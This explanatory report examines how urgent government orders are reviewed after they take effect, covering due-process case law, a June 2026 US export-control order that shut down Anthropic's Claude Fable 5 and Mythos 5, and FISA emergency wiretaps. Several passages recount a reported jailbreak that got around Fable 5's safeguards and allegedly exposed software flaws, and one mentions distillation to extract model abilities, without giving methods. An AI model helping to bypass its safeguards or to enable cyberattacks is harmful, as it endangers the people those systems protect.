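# Reviewing Urgent Government Orders Against AI Systems After They Take Effect

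## Why governments act first and review later

Governments can order some dangerous activities to stop before anyone outside the responsible agency has tested the evidence. Inspectors seize spoiled food and close unsafe mines, and bank regulators suspend bank officers charged with fraud. These are urgent orders, which take effect before the party they bind has had a hearing. After-the-fact review is the examination of such an order by a court, a hearing officer or a legislature once it is in force. AI became subject to urgent orders in June 2026, when the US government issued one against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

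A power to act first and review later raises two practical problems. Someone has to review each order quickly enough for the result to matter, and the law has to stop governments from using the power where the danger is smaller, less likely or less urgent than the power was meant for.

### Restricting a model that is already running

An AI model that answers questions or writes software consists of model weights, a very large collection of trained numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into a reply. The developer, the company that builds the model, usually keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers send requests and receive replies over the internet without getting a copy of the model. Engineers call this a hosted model, and the developer can refuse any request sent to it.

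A restriction on an AI model can be narrow or broad. The developer can block certain users based on the account, organization or country behind each request. It can disable one capability and leave the rest, for instance by cutting the model off from tools that run code, or by having a second program refuse requests about breaking into computer networks. It can cap the requests each customer may send in an hour, which hampers an attacker who needs thousands of attempts but barely affects someone who asks ten questions a day. Or it can stop serving the model to everybody. Screening programs miss disguised requests and refuse innocent ones, and blocked users open new accounts, so an official who distrusts narrow measures has a reason to order a full shutdown without trying them first.

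When the order ends, the developer can technically reverse even a full shutdown by loading the stored weights again. The people who depend on the model are worse off. A company that has built its customer service or software testing around one model cannot switch to another without testing everything again, because a different model responds differently to the same instructions. Restoring the model also does not recover the work missed during the shutdown, and customers who left may not return to the developer.

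An order to the developer cannot fully stop people from using a model once its weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware. The order closes only the developer's own service and download page. The same is true of stolen weights. An urgent order is therefore most useful before release, when there is the least evidence about what people will do with the model.

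### Two ways of being wrong

An official who suspects a model is dangerous can err by stopping a safe model or by leaving a dangerous one running. Stopping a safe model immediately deprives the developer of revenue and disrupts its customers' work, but most of these losses stop growing when the order is lifted. Leaving a dangerous model running can harm people who may never have heard of it. For example, if an attacker uses the model to lock a hospital's records, no later order can restore the treatment that patients missed.

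A government that waits for a full hearing before acting is more likely to leave a dangerous model running. Suppose the hearing takes sixty days. Leaving the model on during that time exposes the public to harm if it is dangerous, while shutting it down imposes sixty days of losses on the developer and its customers if it is safe. The greater the public harm relative to those losses, the less probable the danger must be to justify acting first. Quick review strengthens the case for acting first because it shortens mistaken shutdowns without delaying protection for the public.

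That reasoning assumes the official's suspicion is honest and at least somewhat reliable, and that is open to doubt. Officials have an incentive to order too many shutdowns, because a disaster that follows inaction has a known date and a responsible official, while the harm from a needless shutdown is spread across thousands of customers, few of whom will ever show what they lost. A shutdown also prevents any further record of harmless use, although reviewers can still test the model.

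### What the US Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Due process usually requires some kind of hearing before the loss. Emergencies are an old exception, and six Supreme Court decisions define its limits.

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad and planned to destroy. The company refused, saying that the poultry was sound, that it would keep for three months in the cold, leaving plenty of time for a hearing, and that destroying it would destroy the owner's proof. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company. The justices were concerned that someone would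 have to guard the food until a hearing ended, which would cost money and might not work. The owner could get a hearing afterwards by suing for damages. The inspectors could not rely on their own finding in that suit and would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit. The Court set no deadline for this later review.

The inspectors also stopped any goods, not just the barrels, from entering or leaving the warehouse, which held about $2 million worth on average. They kept this up until the company gave in, and threatened to arrest anyone who tried to move goods. Blocking the whole warehouse seemed to the Court "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the company's lawyer chose not to press the point and the justices did not rule on it. The scope of an order matters for AI too, because an order can disable one capability or shut down the whole service.

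*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned seizures of a product that was not dangerous. Between September and December 1948, federal officials made eleven seizures of Nutrilite, a food supplement of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. They objected to the salesmen's booklet, which had once credited the product with curing or relieving complaints from hay fever to deafness. The distributor cut and rewrote pages, but officials found fault with each new version. The law normally allowed the government to bring only one seizure suit at a time over the same labeling. It could bring many if officials found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that a product was dangerous, that its label was fraudulent, or that the label would materially mislead buyers to their injury.

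The distributor sued on December 30, 1948, according to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A three-judge court in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the distributor on December 14, 1949, in *Mytinger & Casselberry v. Ewing* (1949). The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The Court reasoned that each seizure opened a court case in which the distributor could have a full trial, and that a hearing at some stage is enough where "only property rights are concerned." The majority added that no court could review the preliminary finding of probable cause, since a judge who halted the seizures would deny the public the speedy protection that Congress intended. The supplement's harmlessness made no difference, because Congress had put dangerous goods and misleading labels under the same power.

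Here the statute itself allowed officials to act first in weaker cases. Justice Robert Jackson dissented because of how officials had used it. The trial court had found that the government brought suits in widely separated places to harass the distributor and damage its business before any trial. It had also found that no emergency justified the suits and that the product had been sold for years with the department's knowledge. The majority neither overturned those findings nor discussed them. A right to a hearing "at some stage" does not protect a business that fails before the hearing.

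*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave courts a more careful way to decide how much process is due and when. The case concerned a man whose federal disability payments had stopped before he had an evidentiary hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court told courts to weigh three things:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
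3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that further safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost, even though more than a year typically passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing. The agency had told him its reasons and let him answer in writing. The issue was medical, and doctors' written reports can settle most such issues. Claimants who eventually won also received all the missed payments. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that in the meantime Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession.

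The test favors the government less in a shutdown of an AI model than it did in *Eldridge*. Records of how a model behaved in testing may be as easy to judge on paper as X-rays, but secret intelligence about who is misusing the model is not. A developer that wins also gets its model back but doesn't recover the sales it lost, unless some law provides for payment.

The one clear defeat for a government came in a harness racing case. A horse trained by John Barchi raced in New York on June 22, 1976, and a urine test afterwards showed a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. State rules presumed that he had drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly, and on July 8 an official suspended him for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing, but the law set no deadline for holding one, gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide, and kept the suspension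 in force throughout.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a horse trainer's suspension without a prior hearing because an expert's test result gave probable cause. But it found the lack of a guaranteed prompt hearing afterward unconstitutional. A trainer was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the state had offered no reason for delay. Barchi was entitled to a hearing that would start and finish "without appreciable delay". Automatic expiry after two weeks would not solve this problem for AI orders if review took a month, because the order would have had its full effect before anyone examined it.

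The closest precedent for an order to stop a hosted model is probably an order to stop a mine. Under a 1977 federal law, Interior Department inspectors must immediately halt a surface coal mine if it breaks the rules and creates an immediate danger to the public or significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a coal-waste dam collapsed in West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. A mining company can ask for temporary relief, in effect a stay that suspends the order during review, and the Secretary of the Interior must answer within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless the department has held a public hearing at or near the mine.

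A trial judge in Virginia thought the criteria for immediate orders were too loose. One company had suffered heavy losses from three orders that it later got overturned, and the judge barred further immediate orders until Congress tightened the criteria. He also cut the five-day limit to 24 hours. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed him on each point. The law defined imminent danger by asking whether a reasonable person would stay exposed to the hazard for the time needed to fix it, and the justices found this more specific than other triggers they had upheld. They saw the three overturned orders as evidence that review worked. Nobody had shown that five days was unreasonable or that a shorter time was feasible. The Court added in a footnote that a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action might make a different case, but that three reversals came nowhere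 near proving one.

*Hodel* was a challenge to the law as written, and the justices had no individual stop order to review. The case still matters for AI because a stop order leaves owners in possession of their property, and a developer under a shutdown order likewise keeps its model weights. In a similar challenge a year earlier, *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee stressed that the government was only ordering operators to stop a dangerous activity, not taking physical control of anyone's property.

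The last of the six cases concerned how long the government may delay review. In December 1986, a federal grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him on January 20, 1987, by an ex parte order, meaning one issued after hearing only one side. Ten days later he requested a hearing and got a date 19 days after that, but he sued before the hearing took place. The statute allowed 30 days to hold the hearing and 60 more to decide. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld that timetable and said that the permissible delay depends on the harm it does to the private party, the government's reasons for it, and the likelihood that the first decision was mistaken.

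The reasoning in *Mallen* supports arguments for both slower and faster review of orders against AI systems. The justices warned that an agency rushed into a decision while still in doubt may leave the suspension in place, which doesn't help the suspended person. That favors giving reviewers some time in a complicated technical case. But perhaps the most significant fact for the Court was the indictment, which meant an independent body had already found probable cause and a baseless suspension was unlikely. An agency that acts against a model based on its own tests has no such outside check, so by the Court's logic it should get less time. A finding by an independent testing laboratory before the order might provide that check.

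### Eight questions

Due process sets a low minimum. A ninety-day wait for review can satisfy it, and so can a year if full repayment follows. Anything beyond that minimum depends on the statute, and eight questions show how the arrangements differ.

The *trigger* is the set of facts that must exist, or that officials must believe exist, before they may issue the order. Under different laws, a dam about to fail and a booklet that exaggerated the benefits of vitamins have both been enough. The *decision-maker* also varies. A Chicago food inspector could act alone, whereas the vitamin seizures needed both an agency finding and the Attorney General's agreement to sue.

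The *duty to seek review* falls either on the government or on the party bound by the order. The poultry owner had to sue and the banker had to write a letter, but in the vitamin case the government had to go to court to seize anything. A *deadline* limits how long the reviewer has to decide, and the *default on silence* determines whether the order lapses or continues if the deadline passes without a decision. New York's racing law set no deadline for the hearing and allowed the suspension to continue.

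Under the mining law, an order lapses if the department holds no public hearing within 30 days. The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, but the order does not lapse if the Secretary misses that deadline. ELR's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985) describes a Virginia case in which the Secretary missed it and the court held that pursuing the agency's procedures any further would be futile. Such a finding ordinarily lets a company go straight to a judge. This protects the company less than automatic lapse does, since it has to pay for a lawsuit while its mine stands idle.

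The *standard of review* is how much the reviewer defers to the official who issued the order. A Chicago jury would have decided for itself whether the poultry was bad, but no court could review the finding of probable cause against Nutrilite. *Expiry* is the automatic end of a single order after a fixed time. The banker's suspension had no time limit and lasted until his criminal case ended or the FDIC withdrew it. The *remedy for a wrongful order* may be damages, back payment or only permission to start again.

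## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it from every customer three days later, after the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop providing it to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

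### Eighteen days in June

The order covered two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that limited its use for certain tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to fewer customers.

Security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a safeguard. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed a scramble of about 24 hours.

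At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

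Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it could not reliably determine its users' nationality. An account holder's name and payment card don't establish citizenship. Many requests also reach a model through a customer's own software, so a question sent through an American firm's sales tool might come from a Canadian employee who has never dealt with Anthropic.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the US government in federal court in Washington, DC, calling the harm to its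 business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

The US government lifted the restrictions in two steps. A few days before the end of June, it let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 on a limited basis, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 30 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a license was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on July 1.

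The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the danger depends as much on who uses a model as on what it can do. This sequence also suggests that officials could have started with a limit Anthropic was able to apply, such as a list of approved customers, instead of a nationality rule that closed the whole service.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Administration Regulations, the US export controls that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, apply to software and technical information as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

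An "is informed" letter lets BIS impose a license requirement without the delay for public notice and comment that changing the regulations can involve. BIS writes to one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately. The company can stop the transactions or apply for a license, but the application goes to BIS, which imposed the requirement. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip sale has a known buyer and a delivery that officials can assess, whereas Fable 5 was available at any hour to anyone with an account.

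Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two legal provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with the use of both.

The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to all foreigners, including civilians in countries outside that set, such as a programmer in Toronto. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

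The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorizes interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits an urgent order better, because Congress's examples of interim controls include informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. It also authorizes controls only on exports and similar transfers, and it is unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question.

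BIS's past positions count against the government. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and a Fable 5 user is much like a cloud customer because they never receive the model weights. Anthropic might also have invoked the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software.

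The government could answer that access eventually gives the technology away through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the replies. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code people wrote, slowly and imperfectly, from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If the possibility of extraction doesn't make sharing the running version a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

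Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter was public, thought the order had a plausible legal basis. The model weights are clearly technology, so Commerce could probably keep Anthropic's foreign employees away from them, although some of those employees might be best able to repair the flaw. Some of the models' answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Neither theory easily supports a ban on all foreign use, which would cover a student in Madrid asking for help with an essay. To justify one, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. In January 2026 the US House had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that its members doubted existing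 law covered it.

### What a court could have reviewed

Anthropic's main public argument was that Fable 5 posed no special danger because other companies' models could do the same things. A company can normally make such an argument in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored important evidence or did not give adequate reasons.

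50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the functions that officials exercise under the Export Control Reform Act's control provisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) rules on notice, comment and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review. A judge therefore cannot review under the APA whether the evidence justified the order. In effect, courts must defer almost completely to officials' technical judgment.

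Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because they don't read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress makes that intention very clear. Anthropic could have argued that it had lost the use of its property without a statement of reasons or a guaranteed prompt hearing, much as John Barchi argued over his suspension from horse racing. The company or its users could have claimed that the order restricted speech protected by the First Amendment. Courts can also hear a claim that officials acted outside any power Congress gave them, but they usually require a clear violation.

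Legion relied heavily on this last argument. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many US sanctions. The second act bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protected the model. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. That doctrine had been central to a February 2026 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

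This framing may also help with section 4821. Legion could argue that the exemption covers only functions under the Act, so it does not cover an order outside the Act. The government would likely reply that Congress gave Commerce the job of deciding which technologies need a license.

Legion filed its suit 11 days after the letter, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When reporters asked about the case, the company pointed to its earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic needed Commerce's approval to reopen its service, so it had good reason not to sue the department.

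### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarized. By his account, a "highly credible" partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, he said, and the company refused. Sacks considered the flaw grave and said it made a cyber weapon operable. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

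Anthropic described a much smaller problem. By its account, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that did not unlock the model's abilities in general. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that outside testers, including the US government, had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. It conceded that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would therefore stop every company from releasing new models.

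The accounts conflict most on whether officials asked for a fix before issuing the order. Anthropic's statement of June 12 mentions no such request. Both sides could be partly right if officials asked informally for a change and Anthropic answered that it had seen nothing serious enough to warrant one. A dated, written request would have settled the question, which matters because an order that follows a refusal is much easier to defend as a last resort.

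The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If that fear did drive the decision, Anthropic spent the first days after the order responding to the jailbreak claim instead of the government's main concern.

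Cybersecurity experts wrote an open letter urging the government to reverse the order. Hoefer links their position to a test of incremental risk, under which a government should restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new. DevX's *AI Safety Shouldn’t Mean Hitting the Kill Switch* reports similar objections from people who defend computer networks. They use such models to find and fix flaws, and the shutdown cut off their access while attackers could keep using other tools.

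Hoefer also gives the best defense of the order. Nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is truly new may act too late. On this view, restricting any model that has the capability is reasonable, even if similar models exist. This approach is also easier to administer, because officials don't have to compare the model with everything else available. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which strongly criticizes the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

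This defense does not fit what the government did. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Leaving those models unrestricted made little sense if the danger was the capability. If Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, the government needed evidence comparing it with its rivals, but officials published none. The selective treatment also added to suspicions of retaliation, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

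### How the order ended

Negotiation between Anthropic and the government took the place of a review of the order. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic added more safeguards before the government lifted the export controls, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. It also promised further cooperation with the government, according to DW.

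The word "approve" suggests that officials asked whether the model was acceptable at the end of June. A reviewer would ask whether the order had been justified on June 12, which could have a different answer. The new safeguards might mean that the flaw was serious all along, or only that Anthropic was willing to make a modest concession to get its product back. The government also assessed its own case, since the department that ordered the shutdown decided when to end it.

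Publicity helped too. An "is informed" letter is confidential, but Anthropic announced the order the day it arrived, and its customers could see that the models were gone. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A small developer with a few hundred customers would not have had that advantage.

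Eighteen days is fairly quick compared with the 90 that the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. But a formal procedure would have left a record. The government published no reasons or evidence and held no public hearing, and Rasser found no sign of independent validation of Amazon's claim. No judge decided, before the order ended, whether export law covers access to a hosted model. Commerce could send the same letter to another developer, whose lawyers would have hardly any more guidance than Anthropic's did.

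Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes that Congress create a review agency with emergency powers. The agency would check a reported threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The order would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, and it would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The restriction would also have to match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while emergency orders would be reserved for acute threats to national security. The agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already tested before release, which is more feasible in 72 hours than a full examination of a frontier model.

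### Voluntary testing and the secret framework

The administration had begun to build a testing system before the order. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

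On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The president explicitly said the order did not create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

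Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, and that courts would immediately block any attempt without a plausible statutory basis. In the Fable 5 letter, Commerce used an existing statute to achieve a similar result for two models, and it lifted the restriction before a court could test that prediction.

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI had planned a public launch but limited the release at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

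The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Officials went through the framework with invited companies on August 4. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement. Others had no access to the text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

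Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended or received briefings. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Various officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. Open models are exempt, and the framework does not restrict them once they are public.

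The leaked details all concern testing before release. Axios mentioned no appeal process and no deadline for lifting a restriction. In June, Hoefer observed that the government already had a center that could test frontier models, but no published standard for deciding which findings should lead to which restrictions. If the framework contains such a standard, a developer outside the group cannot check whether officials are following it.

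Pressure to publish the framework grew in the fall. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the text in September. Democrats were still pressing the White House in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

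The June order may have made companies feel less free to refuse, but it cannot explain why the framework exists. Trump had already signed the executive order that required the framework, and the 30-day review period stayed the same afterward. Within days of the shutdown, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that it could be a preview of how the executive order would work in practice. By August, the Center for American Progress was calling the framework voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

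The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this view, though it is circumstantial. OpenAI described the government's request to limit the launch as part of their ongoing engagement, and it might have agreed even if Fable 5 had never gone offline. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", so the company gave up something it wanted. The case for restricting GPT-5.6 also looks weaker than the case against Fable 5, because OpenAI's announcement cited the government's request but no reported jailbreak. Because OpenAI agreed to a request, there was no order for a court to review.

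## Emergency surveillance approvals under FISA

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, lets the Attorney General start an emergency wiretap at once. The Attorney General must then defend the wiretap before a judge, and it must stop within seven days unless the judge approves it. The Commerce Department never had to defend its June order before a judge.

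### The court and its ordinary procedure

Before surveillance begins, FISA normally requires the government to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which meets in secret. The Chief Justice selects the court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A separate panel of three judges reviews the court's decisions.

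A judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and is using, or about to use, the phone line or account the government wants to monitor. The procedure is ex parte throughout, meaning that only the government takes part, because a suspected spy who learned of the application would stop using the phone. An order against an American lasts at most 90 days, and an extension requires a new application and new findings.

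Emergency approvals rest on a different part of FISA from Section 702, the power to monitor foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026).

### Seven days to persuade a judge

50 U.S.C. 1805(e) lets the Attorney General approve surveillance without a court order in an emergency, when the government needs to start before it could get an order with due diligence. The Attorney General must first reasonably determine that such an emergency exists and that the facts would support an ordinary order.

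The emergency finding concerns only time. It doesn't require a threat to anyone's life, so a slow-moving espionage case can qualify if the suspect is about to make one important call. The second finding does more to keep weak cases out, because the Attorney General needs the same probable cause that a judge will look for a few days later. Congress set a stricter condition for a related power in section 1805(f). If a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad turns up in the United States, the agency may continue monitoring for up to 72 hours, but only if its head determines that a gap in surveillance would pose a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

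When approving the surveillance, the Attorney General must also inform a judge of the FISA court, personally or through someone else. This means someone outside the Justice Department knows about the surveillance and can expect an application, although the judge doesn't rule on anything yet. The department must file a full application as soon as practicable, and no later than seven days after the approval.

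The surveillance ends when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or when seven days have passed without an order, whichever comes first. If the Attorney General approves a wiretap at noon on a Monday and the department files its application at nine the next Monday morning, the judge has three hours to approve the application before the wiretap must stop. The department therefore has good reason to file early.

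So the government must seek review, and the approval lapses without a court order. The standard of review is also fairly demanding, because the judge makes a fresh finding of probable cause instead of asking whether the Attorney General's belief was reasonable.

If the court refuses approval, the government may not use the information agents have already recorded, or evidence derived from it, in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Federal officers also may not otherwise use or disclose what they learned about an American without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception to this second limit if the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

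The same limits apply if the surveillance stops early and no judge ever approves it. Without that rule, agents could listen for three days, get what they wanted and never apply to the court. The sanction is weaker when the information concerns foreigners, because intelligence officers can still act on it outside official proceedings. The law makes the Attorney General responsible for checking compliance, so the Justice Department largely checks its own mistakes.

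### From 24 hours to seven days

The 1978 law gave officials only 24 hours to apply for court approval of emergency surveillance. Congress set the same limit for emergency physical searches when it extended FISA to them in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006*. In December 2001, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2002* raised the limit to 72 hours so that officials could put an application together without extraordinary effort. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 raised it again, to seven days. The Justice Department had argued that it needed a week to prepare an accurate application, get senior officials to approve it and satisfy the court.

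Both reasons concern the work of preparing an application. They have some merit, because hurried officials make mistakes, and the Supreme Court gave a similar warning about rushed agencies in *Mallen*. But someone the government should never have monitored can now lose seven days of privacy instead of one. A longer limit also makes the emergency route more convenient, so officials may be tempted to use it when they could have waited.

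Officials used emergency approvals far more after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Attorneys general had authorized 47 emergency searches in the previous 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in March 2003 that he had authorized more than 170 since the attacks. The rate rose from about two a year to more than nine a month. *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General John Ashcroft* (2003) lists the 170 among the more than 1,000 FISA applications of 2002, which would make the monthly rate higher.

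Critics suspected that investigators were bringing routine criminal cases under the cover of national security. The increase alone doesn't prove this, since it had other possible causes. Ashcroft also said that counterterrorism investigations had doubled in a year, and Congress had just tripled the time limit. The Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed just after the attacks, had also authorized faster use of FISA warrants, according to Fox News' *Attorney General Gives FISA Court a Workout*.

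The number of emergency approvals the court later refused would be a better test. GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Attorney General to tell the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress twice a year how many emergency approvals there were and how many the court then approved or denied. The annual public report need not include either number. The latest one, which the Justice Department (2026) sent to Congress in April, lists 254 final applications for 2025 but not how many began as emergencies. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the power has spread to weaker cases.

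### Letters that promised a subpoena

In the same years, the FBI had a much looser way of acting before it completed the legal process. After the 2001 attacks, a telephone company analyst worked in the bureau's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Agents first gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas for the records, but later used "exigent letters", which cited an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow.

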